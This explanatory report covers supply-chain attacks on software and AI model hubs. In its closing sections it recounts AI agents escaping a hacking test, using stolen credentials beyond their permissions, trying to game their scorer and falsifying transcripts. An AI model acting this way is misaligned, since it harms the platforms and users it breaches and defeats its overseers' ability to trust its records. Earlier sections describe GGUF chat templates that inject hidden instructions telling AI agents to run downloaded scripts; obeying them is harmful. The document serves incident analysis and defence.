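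The attacker used a developer's GitHub account to upload a program that searches the disk for secrets. They replaced the files attached to five existing releases, 0.11.0 to 0.15.0, rather than publishing a new version, so even a user who chose an older version could receive the malicious program.

OpenSourceMalware found that the attacker had built the malicious program on an ordinary workstation, without touching the source code or OVHcloud's build pipeline. The malicious file therefore reached users who downloaded a finished program from GitHub, directly or through an installer, but not those who compiled the tool from source or used the Docker image.

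OVHcloud deleted the malicious files before outsiders could archive them, so OpenSourceMalware had nothing to analyse. Klaba called the program poor in quality but able to do its job, so somebody at OVHcloud had presumably examined it. Without the file, users have to assume the worst, and Klaba asked them to change every secret on their disks.

### A setting and a stolen account

Klaba said the issue arose because OVHcloud had not enabled release immutability, a GitHub option that prevents anyone from changing a release's files after publication. Anyone with the right permissions could therefore replace the files without going through the company's automated checks. OVHcloud switched the option on and declared the incident closed.

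Leaving the setting off was a weak point, and turning it on would have stopped this replacement. But that explains only what the attacker could do with the developer's account, not how they got into it. An attacker who still controlled an account with those permissions might publish a malicious new release instead, perhaps numbered 0.16.1. That would be more conspicuous than replacing old files, but users who always fetch the newest version would receive it. OVHcloud therefore also has to be sure that the attacker no longer controls the account.

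OpenSourceMalware looked further back and found that in March someone had rewritten the history of several personal repositories belonging to the same GitHub account and hidden a malicious loader in them. The loader finds its next instructions through a transaction on the Solana blockchain. The wallet involved is a known sign of GlassWorm, a group that has targeted software developers since at least early 2025.

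The changes in March are good evidence that someone other than the owner could already write to the account's repositories seven months before the attack on OVHcloud. The wallet connects those changes to GlassWorm. The researchers describe the last step, from the compromise in March to the uploads in October, as an inference. It is reasonable, because a thief who keeps a working credential can use it at any time. But the thief could also have sold the credential, or a second attacker could have got into the account separately.

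The inference is harder to assess because in May CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, shut down all four channels through which GlassWorm controlled its infected machines. This cut the group off from those machines but would not have revoked credentials it had already stolen, so GlassWorm, or anyone it had passed them to, could still have carried out the attack in October.

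The account's login records might show which explanation is right, if they go back far enough. A single session or token in use from March to October would support the researchers' explanation. A new login from a different address in October would suggest a second theft but not prove it, because attackers can easily change addresses.

If OpenSourceMalware is right, the entry point in the OVHcloud case was the takeover of the developer's account in March or earlier, and the weak point that allowed it remains unknown. The altered personal repositories were outside what a company normally monitors on GitHub, so OVHcloud could have reviewed every change to its own code that summer without seeing any sign of the attack.

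### What a vendor must disclose

AOMEI's customers learned of the attack in October, more than four months after AOMEI did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is meant to shorten such delays. It applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever they are based, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The text adopted in 2024, which may have been amended since, requires manufacturers to follow three steps when reporting a severe incident that affects a product's security.

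| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The nature of the incident, a first assessment, and what the manufacturer has done and users can do |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A detailed description with severity and impact, the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident, and the measures taken or under way |

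The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Act's preamble gives an example of a severe incident in which an attacker inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to deliver security updates. This describes the cPGuard attack almost exactly. For a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

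The attacks on cPGuard and OVHcloud's tool came after the duties began. If the Act covers both products, OPSShield's final report would be due by about 5 December and OVHcloud's by about 22 November. OVHcloud could name the missing setting as the root cause, although the researchers' findings suggest that its report should give at least as much space to the stolen account. OPSShield could report the crafted requests to its billing portal as the probable cause without knowing which flaw those requests exploited.

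The Act requires only a probable cause, and allows a type of threat in place of a root cause. This is sensible, because a vendor cannot recover a request that its server never logged, whatever the deadline. But a vendor could probably satisfy the rule by reporting unauthorised access to its update server, which is roughly what AOMEI has confirmed, without identifying the entry point. The Act also does not require the manufacturer to publish the report, so other vendors with the same weakness may never see it.

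The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and that duty might have made the greatest difference at AOMEI. It probably did not apply, because the attack came to light before September 2026. In a similar case today, much would depend on when the vendor became aware of the incident, since the deadlines run from then. A vendor that sincerely blames tampering in transit could argue that it does not yet know of any incident on its own systems. That would be hard to maintain after someone had shown it a malicious file fetched directly from its server, as ManageEngine did on 16 July.

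## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

An attacker can upload a malicious model to Hugging Face from their own account, so there may be no intruder to look for, unlike in the AOMEI, OPSShield and OVHcloud cases. (The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems was a separate incident.) Investigators of a malicious upload have to explain why people trusted the file and why Hugging Face's scans missed it. The answer depends partly on the file format, because attackers can hide malicious content in different places in each format.

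### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python follows in order to rebuild a Python object. Most of them create simple data such as numbers and lists, but some fetch a function by name from any library on the computer, and others call that function. Developers find this convenient because many models contain objects that only a library's own code can rebuild. But the interpreter doesn't check whether a function rebuilds part of a model or runs system commands. If an attacker puts a harmful call in the file, it runs as soon as a program loads the model. According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), the danger has been publicly known since 2011.

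Hugging Face introduced safetensors in September 2022. A file in this format contains only arrays of numbers, called tensors, and a header giving the position of each, with no executable instructions. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file unless the declared tensors fill it exactly, so an attacker can't add a hidden program at the end. But the format protects only the weights, and a repository can still hold a malicious script or chat template beside them.

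GGUF followed in August 2023. A GGUF file contains a header, settings, a table of tensors and the tensors themselves, in that order, and loading it does not involve pickle. The settings include the chat template. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains that the template is needed because chat models are trained on conversations in a particular format. Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted engine without access to the operating system, so it can't normally start other software, but it can add text that the model reads and the user never sees.

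An attacker can also hide a whole program at the end of a GGUF file. The software that runs the model reads only the parts listed in the header and ignores anything after the last tensor without giving a warning, so the model works as before. The hidden program does nothing until someone extracts and runs it.

Pickle is still common, though less so among new models. Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two samples are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most publishers of new models have stopped using pickle while older pickle files stay in use. The most downloaded pickle model in the later sample,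 from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### A false copy of OpenAI's privacy filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone then published a repository with the same name under an account called Open-OSS. The security company HiddenLayer identified it as malicious on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The only difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a setup script.

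The script first ran decoy code that looked like a model loading. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

HiddenLayer does not report what Hugging Face's scans showed for this repository. A pickle scanner would have had nothing to find, because the attack used an ordinary Python script, and a program stored on another server sent out the stolen passwords. The attacker could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository, so the repository's history does not show what each visitor received.

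The repository's apparent popularity gave users a reason to trust it. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, since 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The evidence for the downloads is less direct, but 244,000 in 18 hours is nearly four a second, which would be remarkable for an unknown account, and a program can download the same file repeatedly. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and could be far smaller than the number of downloads.

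Investigators found that some of the false accounts also followed an account named anthfu. It had uploaded six repositories on 24 April under names that borrowed from well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. These contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. That is good evidence of a common attacker, because whoever controlled the address decided what all seven repositories would run. The upload date also shows that the attacker had been active on the hub for 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery.

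The evidence linking the attack to a known group is weaker. The server that delivered the password stealer had also delivered another program, which contacted a server used in an attack through the npm package trevlo. That attack installed ValleyRAT, a remote-control program. Researchers attribute ValleyRAT exclusively to a Chinese group called Silver Fox, according to The Hacker News (2026). HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are possibly linked. That caution is sensible because separate criminals can use the same server.

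Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024) notes that Hugging Face has verified the profiles of large companies such as OpenAI since 2022, so users could have checked whether the model came from OpenAI's own account. Impersonation was already a known problem. In 2024 the security company Protect AI found accounts posing as Facebook, Visa and SpaceX, and users downloaded a fake 23andMe model thousands of times before anyone noticed. The privacy-filter attacker also used the trending list. If the hub ranks repositories by numbers that anyone can produce automatically, the ranking becomes a weak point.

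### A hidden program activated days later

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security site Malspark, reading the files without running any model. The scan parsed 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, from the accounts Mir2k and timdedid.

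Mir2k had published two models advertised as uncensored, meaning they would answer requests other models refuse. Each file had a Windows program in the unread space after its weights, but the chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker replaced both. The new templates added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The program, named ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

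*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) stresses that chatting with the model was not enough to infect a computer, because the user had to run the command. But people who run models locally often get commands from them and may not find another one suspicious.

The three timdedid models were identical copies and contained no program. They targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. If the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script from a hijacked website and run it. Düzgün could not recover that script, so nobody has established what it would have done.

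| Models | Downloads by 27 November | What had to happen for an infection |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, larger model | 1,488 | The user runs a command that the model prints |
| Mir2k, smaller model | 458 | The same |
| timdedid, three copies | 482 | An agent with command access follows the false instruction |

These add up to the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün reports. The article's title describes them as more than 2,400 victims, but its text includes the caveat that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November also lacked the command. The number of infected computers is therefore probably much lower, but no source gives a figure.

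Reports disagree on how long the Mir2k models lay dormant. ThreatRoundup says the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, which condenses a Japanese news report, dates the first model to 14 November and the second to two days later. The models were dormant for either four days or up to 12. The repositories' change histories would settle this, but they are probably no longer public.

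All five models were still online on 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article by 黃 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that Hugging Face had removed them by 29 November, when the download count stood at 2,807. Some of the extra 379 downloads may have come from researchers and curious readers. Removal does not affect copies on users' disks. ThreatRoundup also lists a copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, a service that Hugging Face does not control.

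Because activation was delayed, the result of a template check depended on its date. On 25 November the Mir2k templates were still harmless, and only a check of the unread space would have revealed the hidden program. Users who had pinned the earlier version would have kept the harmless template and the hidden program, with nothing to start it.

### What "only five" means

Düzgün's scan found five models in 3.27 million repositories, or about one per 650,000. This low rate is reassuring about the attacks Düzgün looked for, both parts of which were already known. Pillar Security (2025) had warned about malicious templates 16 months earlier, when public platforms already held over 1.5 million GGUF files, and researchers had hidden malware in a model file in 2021. If many attackers had adopted the simplest versions of these attacks, the scan should have found more of them.

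The count is much weaker evidence about malware on Hugging Face as a whole. All five cases involved GGUF templates or unread space, so it provides no information about pickle files that run code, setup scripts like the one in the false privacy filter, or hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights. It also covers a single day, so it excludes repositories that Hugging Face had already removed and anything uploaded later.

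The next attack came within days. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (hosted demo pages) and 201 model repositories that attackers used to lead people to a password stealer. Most of the activity took place on 29 and 30 November. The pages sent visitors to GitHub and then to an outside site. Some of the model repositories were empty, so a scan of model files would have found nothing in them. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces.

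By May 2026, Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). These are automatic flags, and many concern functions that harmless models also use, whereas a person identified an attack in each of Düzgün's five models. Neither figure is an estimate of how many malicious models the hub holds.

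Malicious templates are also hard to define. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a separate study of GGUF files, found that nearly all of them carry a template and had to define what counted as "concerning". Many ordinary templates contain conditions and extra instructions, for example to let a model use tools. A malicious template may differ only in what its instructions tell the model to do.

### What Hugging Face scans

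Hugging Face began checking model files for unsafe code in November 2021 and added Protect AI's scanner in 2024. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five tools that the hub was using by July 2026: ClamAV and VirusTotal, which look for ordinary malware, and PickleScan, Protect AI's Guardian and a JFrog scanner, which examine the models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hub also searches for passwords and keys that publishers have accidentally left in their files. The same paper found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for users' models on Kaggle, another large hub.

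PickleScan identifies the functions a pickle file would import and checks them against lists of safe and dangerous functions. If a function is on neither list, users have to judge it themselves, which most of them are unable to do.

Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle models on Hugging Face with a scan result, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" models by hand and found them all harmless. Most were versions of Ultralytics' YOLO models, which use a general Python function that attackers could also misuse. Another 685 pickle models had no valid scan result, and the researchers found nothing malicious in those either. If a third of scanned models are labelled "caution" and the "unsafe" labels turn out to be false alarms, users will probably learn to ignore both labels.

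Scans also miss malicious files. In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious pickle models that the hub's scans had passed. The attacker had packed them in an unusual way and the pickle data was damaged. PickleScan reported an error but did not detect the dangerous functions, although Python would have run them before reaching the damaged part. The models seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face removed the models and improved PickleScan.

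### Attacks designed to defeat scanners

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 22 routes in five common machine-learning libraries by which a program can load pickle data. The scanners tested missed 19 of them entirely. The paper also identifies 133 functions in ordinary libraries that an attacker could misuse, and the best of four scanners missed 89% of these. The researchers informed the vendors, several of which acknowledged the findings.

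Pradhan and colleagues tested a newer set of attacks on ten scanners and four hubs. Their most effective attack had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which allows only a short list of approved functions. The researchers know of no earlier attack that defeated this loader.

These rates apply to attackers who have studied the scanners and designed files to evade them, not to all malicious uploads. They also go out of date. When Pradhan and colleagues tried a published example of the attacks by Liu's group, six of eight scanners detected it. But the scanners were only partly fixed. Qin and colleagues later ran the newest versions of three scanners on seven examples of the loading routes, and none could read any of them. A scanner that cannot read a file at least gives no false assurance, as long as the hub displays the failure as a warning.

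### Two defences and their costs

PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions a genuine model from that library needs, and blocks all others during loading. It does not try to recognise malicious files. In a test with 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, it blocked all the malicious ones but also refused to load 51 (20.2%) of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 by hand and in a sandbox and concluded that it was harmless, so at least one of the models counted as malicious was mislabelled.

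A loader that refuses harmless models can weaken security, because users who need those models will look for a way around it. PyTorch's restricted loader already has this problem. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader refused. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, turned the restriction off so that their own models would work. This helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues found so few safeguards in the programs they studied.

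Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks both which functions a model uses and how it uses them. It lets the machine-learning library locate the pickle data, as in a normal load, then works through the instructions without carrying out the risky ones. It records what each suspicious function would have done, and a language model judges whether this is consistent with rebuilding a model. For instance, the general function in the YOLO files is harmless when it reconnects parts of the model.

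| Scanner | Test files | Files it could scan | False alarms among harmless files scanned | Attack files detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 715 | 97.5% | 25.4% | 2 of 9 |
| ModelScan | 715 | 69.8% | 4.2% | 0 of 9 |
| Fickling | 715 | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0 of 9 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 100% | 0.7% | 92 of 92 |

The figures come from Qin and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors DITTO, because they chose the nine attack files to expose weaknesses in the other scanners, and the harmless files include the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly called unsafe. On a larger set of 1,051 files that included these 715, DITTO still did clearly better than the best existing scanner, scoring 0.966 against 0.776 on a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But the 92 attacks in that set do not include those by Pradhan's group, so the result doesn't show how well DITTO would detect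 them.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when malicious files are rare:

share of alerts that are genuine = malicious files flagged ÷ all files flagged

If ten of the 9,544 pickle models in Qin and colleagues' survey were malicious, a scanner that caught all ten and had DITTO's false-positive rate would also flag about 67 harmless models. Only 13% of its alerts would be genuine, but a person could review all 77 flagged models in a few days. At PickleScan's false-positive rate, the scanner would flag about 2,400 harmless models, and fewer than one alert in 200 would be genuine.

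Switching from pickle to another format does not remove the risk entirely either. Digregorio and colleagues examined model-loading features that their makers promote as secure and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library whose recommended format stores the model's structure as plain data. The researchers also found in a survey that security labels led practitioners to trust these features despite the flaws.

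### Checks outside pickle

None of this research would have helped much against the May and November attacks, since neither relied on pickle. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the five GGUF models while they were online.

The unread space should be easy to check, because the header of a GGUF file gives the position and size of every tensor. A hub can calculate where the model ends and compare that with the size of the file. Anything beyond a little padding needs an explanation. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this check and can rebuild the file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. Programs that run GGUF models could also refuse files with extra data, as the safetensors loader already does.

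Templates are harder to judge, but a converted model should usually have the same template as the original. A hub could compare the two and look more closely at any difference, especially if the publisher changes the template days after the upload and leaves the weights alone. This would cause some false alarms, because people who convert models sometimes correct mistakes in the template. Users can also replace the built-in template with one they have reviewed, as ThreatRoundup advises. Checking the template in the downloaded file is safer than reading it on the hub's website, since Pillar Security warned that an attacker could make the website display a clean template while the file contained a different one.

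In June 2025, Pillar Security told Hugging Face about the danger, as well as LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally. According to Pillar, the replies indicated that the platforms did not consider it a vulnerability in their own systems and left users to vet the models they download.

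## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The attackers in the previous section uploaded malicious models from ordinary accounts. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, which might have let them alter a model without its publisher's password. These agents were language models that run commands on their own to complete a task. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, and they had left their test environment and reached the internet.

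Hugging Face reported no altered public models, which is hard to establish for a hub with millions of repositories. It also recovered a long record of the intruder's commands. None of the vendors in the earlier cases reported having such a record.

### The disclosure of 16 July

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's monitoring system found the intrusion by connecting several unusual signals. The system uses a language model to separate real threats from routine activity. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert. The intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the response was slower that weekend.

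The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes datasets automatically, and two flaws in that process let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines. From there, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters, groups of machines that work together.

Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. It also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens.

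According to a fuller timeline published on 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, one of the two flaws only revealed files on the machine, including passwords and tokens. The first disclosure had said that both flaws let the intruder run code. By OpenAI's timeline, the file-reading flaw exposed credentials about eleven and a half hours before the agents ran their first command, so any search for misuse of those credentials has to start from the time they were exposed.

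### Three days inside the platform

The times below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, except the last, which comes from Hugging Face's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 users' access tokens, all with permission to upload, in a public dataset on Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine opens the malicious dataset and returns internal settings and credentials |
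| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Agents obtain a key to the company's VPN |
| 12 July, 16:18 | Agents collect more credentials, including some for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents connect an outside machine to the internal network and list the source code repositories |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
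| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |

OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, taken full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face had mentioned only "several credentials" and a limited set of internal datasets, but had also said its assessment was incomplete.

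Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of them took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

The attack then weakened because many of the agents, including all its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. Hugging Face could not have seen this. The finding comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended the agents but could not find out which. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and asked the cloud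 company Modal to lock them out of a customer's machine that they had been using as a base.

Hugging Face says the agents accessed the contents of only five customer datasets. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these datasets held solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, and to a similar test called CyberGym. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later softened this claim, and now says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the two tests.

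### The entry point

Hugging Face calls the flaws in its dataset processing the root vulnerability. But the agents also needed an account to upload the dataset. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen them create one successfully, and OpenAI's report says they combined exposed user credentials with the flaws. The entry point was therefore probably the first use of a stranger's token on 10 July. The flaws were the weak points that let the agents get from an ordinary account into the platform.

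Hugging Face was right to focus its repairs on the flaws. Revoking the exposed tokens would have slowed these agents, but a human attacker could have opened an account and uploaded the same dataset.

The tokens matter more for finding out what the agents changed, and the sources disagree on how many there were. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. OpenAI also found that other agents had used six exposed Hugging Face tokens on 26 May, during unrelated work. One of these agents had added a file to a repository associated with a user's account. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion, but it means an agent had written to the hub under someone else's name more than six weeks before Hugging Face's timeline begins.

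### Checking millions of repositories

On 16 July Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence" that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its own container images and published packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger, although the company did not explain how it had checked either. Hugging Face has far fewer packages and images of its own than models on its hub, so staff could have compared each package and image with the output of its build job.

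Hugging Face could check the hub itself by recalculating the hash of every stored file and comparing it with the recorded one. This would reveal a file swapped in storage, unless the intruder had also changed the record, but it would miss a change made with a stolen user token, because the hub would have recorded the new hash as usual. To find such changes, Hugging Face would have to list every upload from the affected accounts and ask their owners which ones they had made. Publishers who kept their original files, or signed them, could check the hub's copies without relying on its records.

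Checking a random sample would be quicker but would miss a small attack. If an intruder altered k of the hub's N models and staff checked n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one altered model ≈ 1 − (1 − n ÷ N)^k

A random sample of 10,000 of the two million models has about a 78% chance of including an altered model if the intruder altered 300, but only a 0.5% chance if they altered one. An attacker who wanted to reach many users would probably choose one popular model.

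Hugging Face has not said that it used any of these methods. Its 27 July timeline is firmer than the first disclosure and says that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. By then the company had worked through the agents' commands, so it may have searched them for changes to public files. That would be a sensible way to narrow the search, but only if the record of commands is complete.

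The agents did write to public datasets. According to OpenAI, they used one to send commands to the compromised machines and collect the results. They "repurposed" another to store private data, including an encrypted archive split into five parts. Hugging Face's statement must mean that nobody altered content other users relied on. OpenAI does not say who owned the second dataset. If it belonged to a user whose token the agents had found, that user's dataset was altered, even if the change did not harm people who downloaded it.

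Even so, the agents probably left the public models alone, because they wanted information about their test and altering a popular model would not have helped them get it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This argument depends on knowing who the intruder was and what it wanted, which Hugging Face did not know on 16 July.

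### A change that never reached a release

On 13 July the agents came closer to a supply-chain attack. They used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and opened a draft pull request, which Wijk and colleagues say had a misleadingly innocent description. This started an automated build job, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal to an outside address. OpenAI reports that the pull request closed without a merge or a release.

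The agents could therefore write to the source code and run commands in the build pipeline, but no altered package reached users. Build jobs can often read valuable secrets, as they could at LiteLLM. Checking the published packages would not show which secrets Hugging Face's build job had exposed, so the company would have to treat everything the job could read as stolen.

The agents did substitute a file inside OpenAI by getting an internal server to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its jobs had used the image.

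### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, neither it nor OpenAI knew which model had powered the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on one of its internal systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July they examined files that the agents had left in an account with an outside storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI reported so that Hugging Face could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

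*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that the matching credentials made OpenAI realise the two incidents were the same. OpenAI's report says only that the match made this possible. Two intruders could have stolen the same credentials, and anyone could have used the storage account because its owner's password had leaked online, so neither match is conclusive. The appearance of an internal OpenAI server's name would be much harder to explain if the attacks were unrelated. Together, the three matches left little doubt, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

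Hugging Face evidently had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, but it is unclear whether anyone there noticed the server's name before 20 July or understood what it meant.

OpenAI could have begun its own investigation sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided to let continue. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

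### What each company could see

| Investigator | Main evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs, and some of the agents' logs from the customer's machine at Modal | Who ran the agents, and what they did before they reached that machine |
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and messages, its own servers, and the files in the storage account | Hugging Face's internal logs and its list of replaced credentials |
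| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to either company's systems |

The agents passed commands and results through public datasets and the machine at Modal instead of connecting directly from OpenAI to the machines they had compromised, so Hugging Face's own logs led to other companies' services. Hugging Face's investigation got further because it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal machine while stopping the attack. It matched them against its platform logs, which showed whether a command had taken effect.

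OpenAI, by contrast, could read what its agents had tried to do and what results they reported, but it needed evidence from Hugging Face to confirm the effects there. According to OpenAI (2026), CrowdStrike helped it check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

The accounts still give different times for events on the Modal machine. Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first command with full administrator rights there to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code execution to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, so its earlier time is probably more accurate, and OpenAI's times may only mark the first events it could confirm. The difference does not affect the dates of the intrusion into Hugging Face.

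The disagreement about motive is more substantial. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many of the agents had decided that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there were no genuine solutions to steal, and were looking for a way to trick the scorer. Downloading datasets about the test is consistent with both explanations, so the commands alone could not have settled the matter. The researchers' explanation is better supported because they could read the agents' reasoning.

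### How far to trust the attacker's records

These records showed how the agents got in, which credentials they took, the order in which they moved through the systems and who was running them. Such details remained unknown in most of the earlier cases. Wijk and colleagues also used the records to estimate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The logs are less reliable as proof that something did not happen. Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs from the outside machine and does not estimate how many actions are missing. If the recovered logs covered 90% of the actions, almost 2,000 would be missing, and a single one could have altered a model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board the agents used to coordinate, but they did not examine how far the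 agents had compromised Hugging Face.

An attacker can also falsify its own records. To hide cheating from the scorer, the agents developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit them. The researchers think it unlikely that the messages were edited but cannot rule it out. Hugging Face's platform logs are useful because they provide a separate record of the same events.

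The volume of material also made the attack difficult to analyze. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it submitted, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found errors in its work and expect they missed others. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

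Even a complete record of these agents' actions would not show whether anyone else had used the same flaws before July. Hugging Face would have to check its own logs for that, as far back as it kept them.

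## Hidden behaviour in model weights and the problem of tracing it

In the cases so far, investigators had a script, a chat template or a list of commands to read. An attacker who alters only the weights leaves none of these. The file contains numbers, as every model file does, and loads normally even in a safe format such as safetensors.

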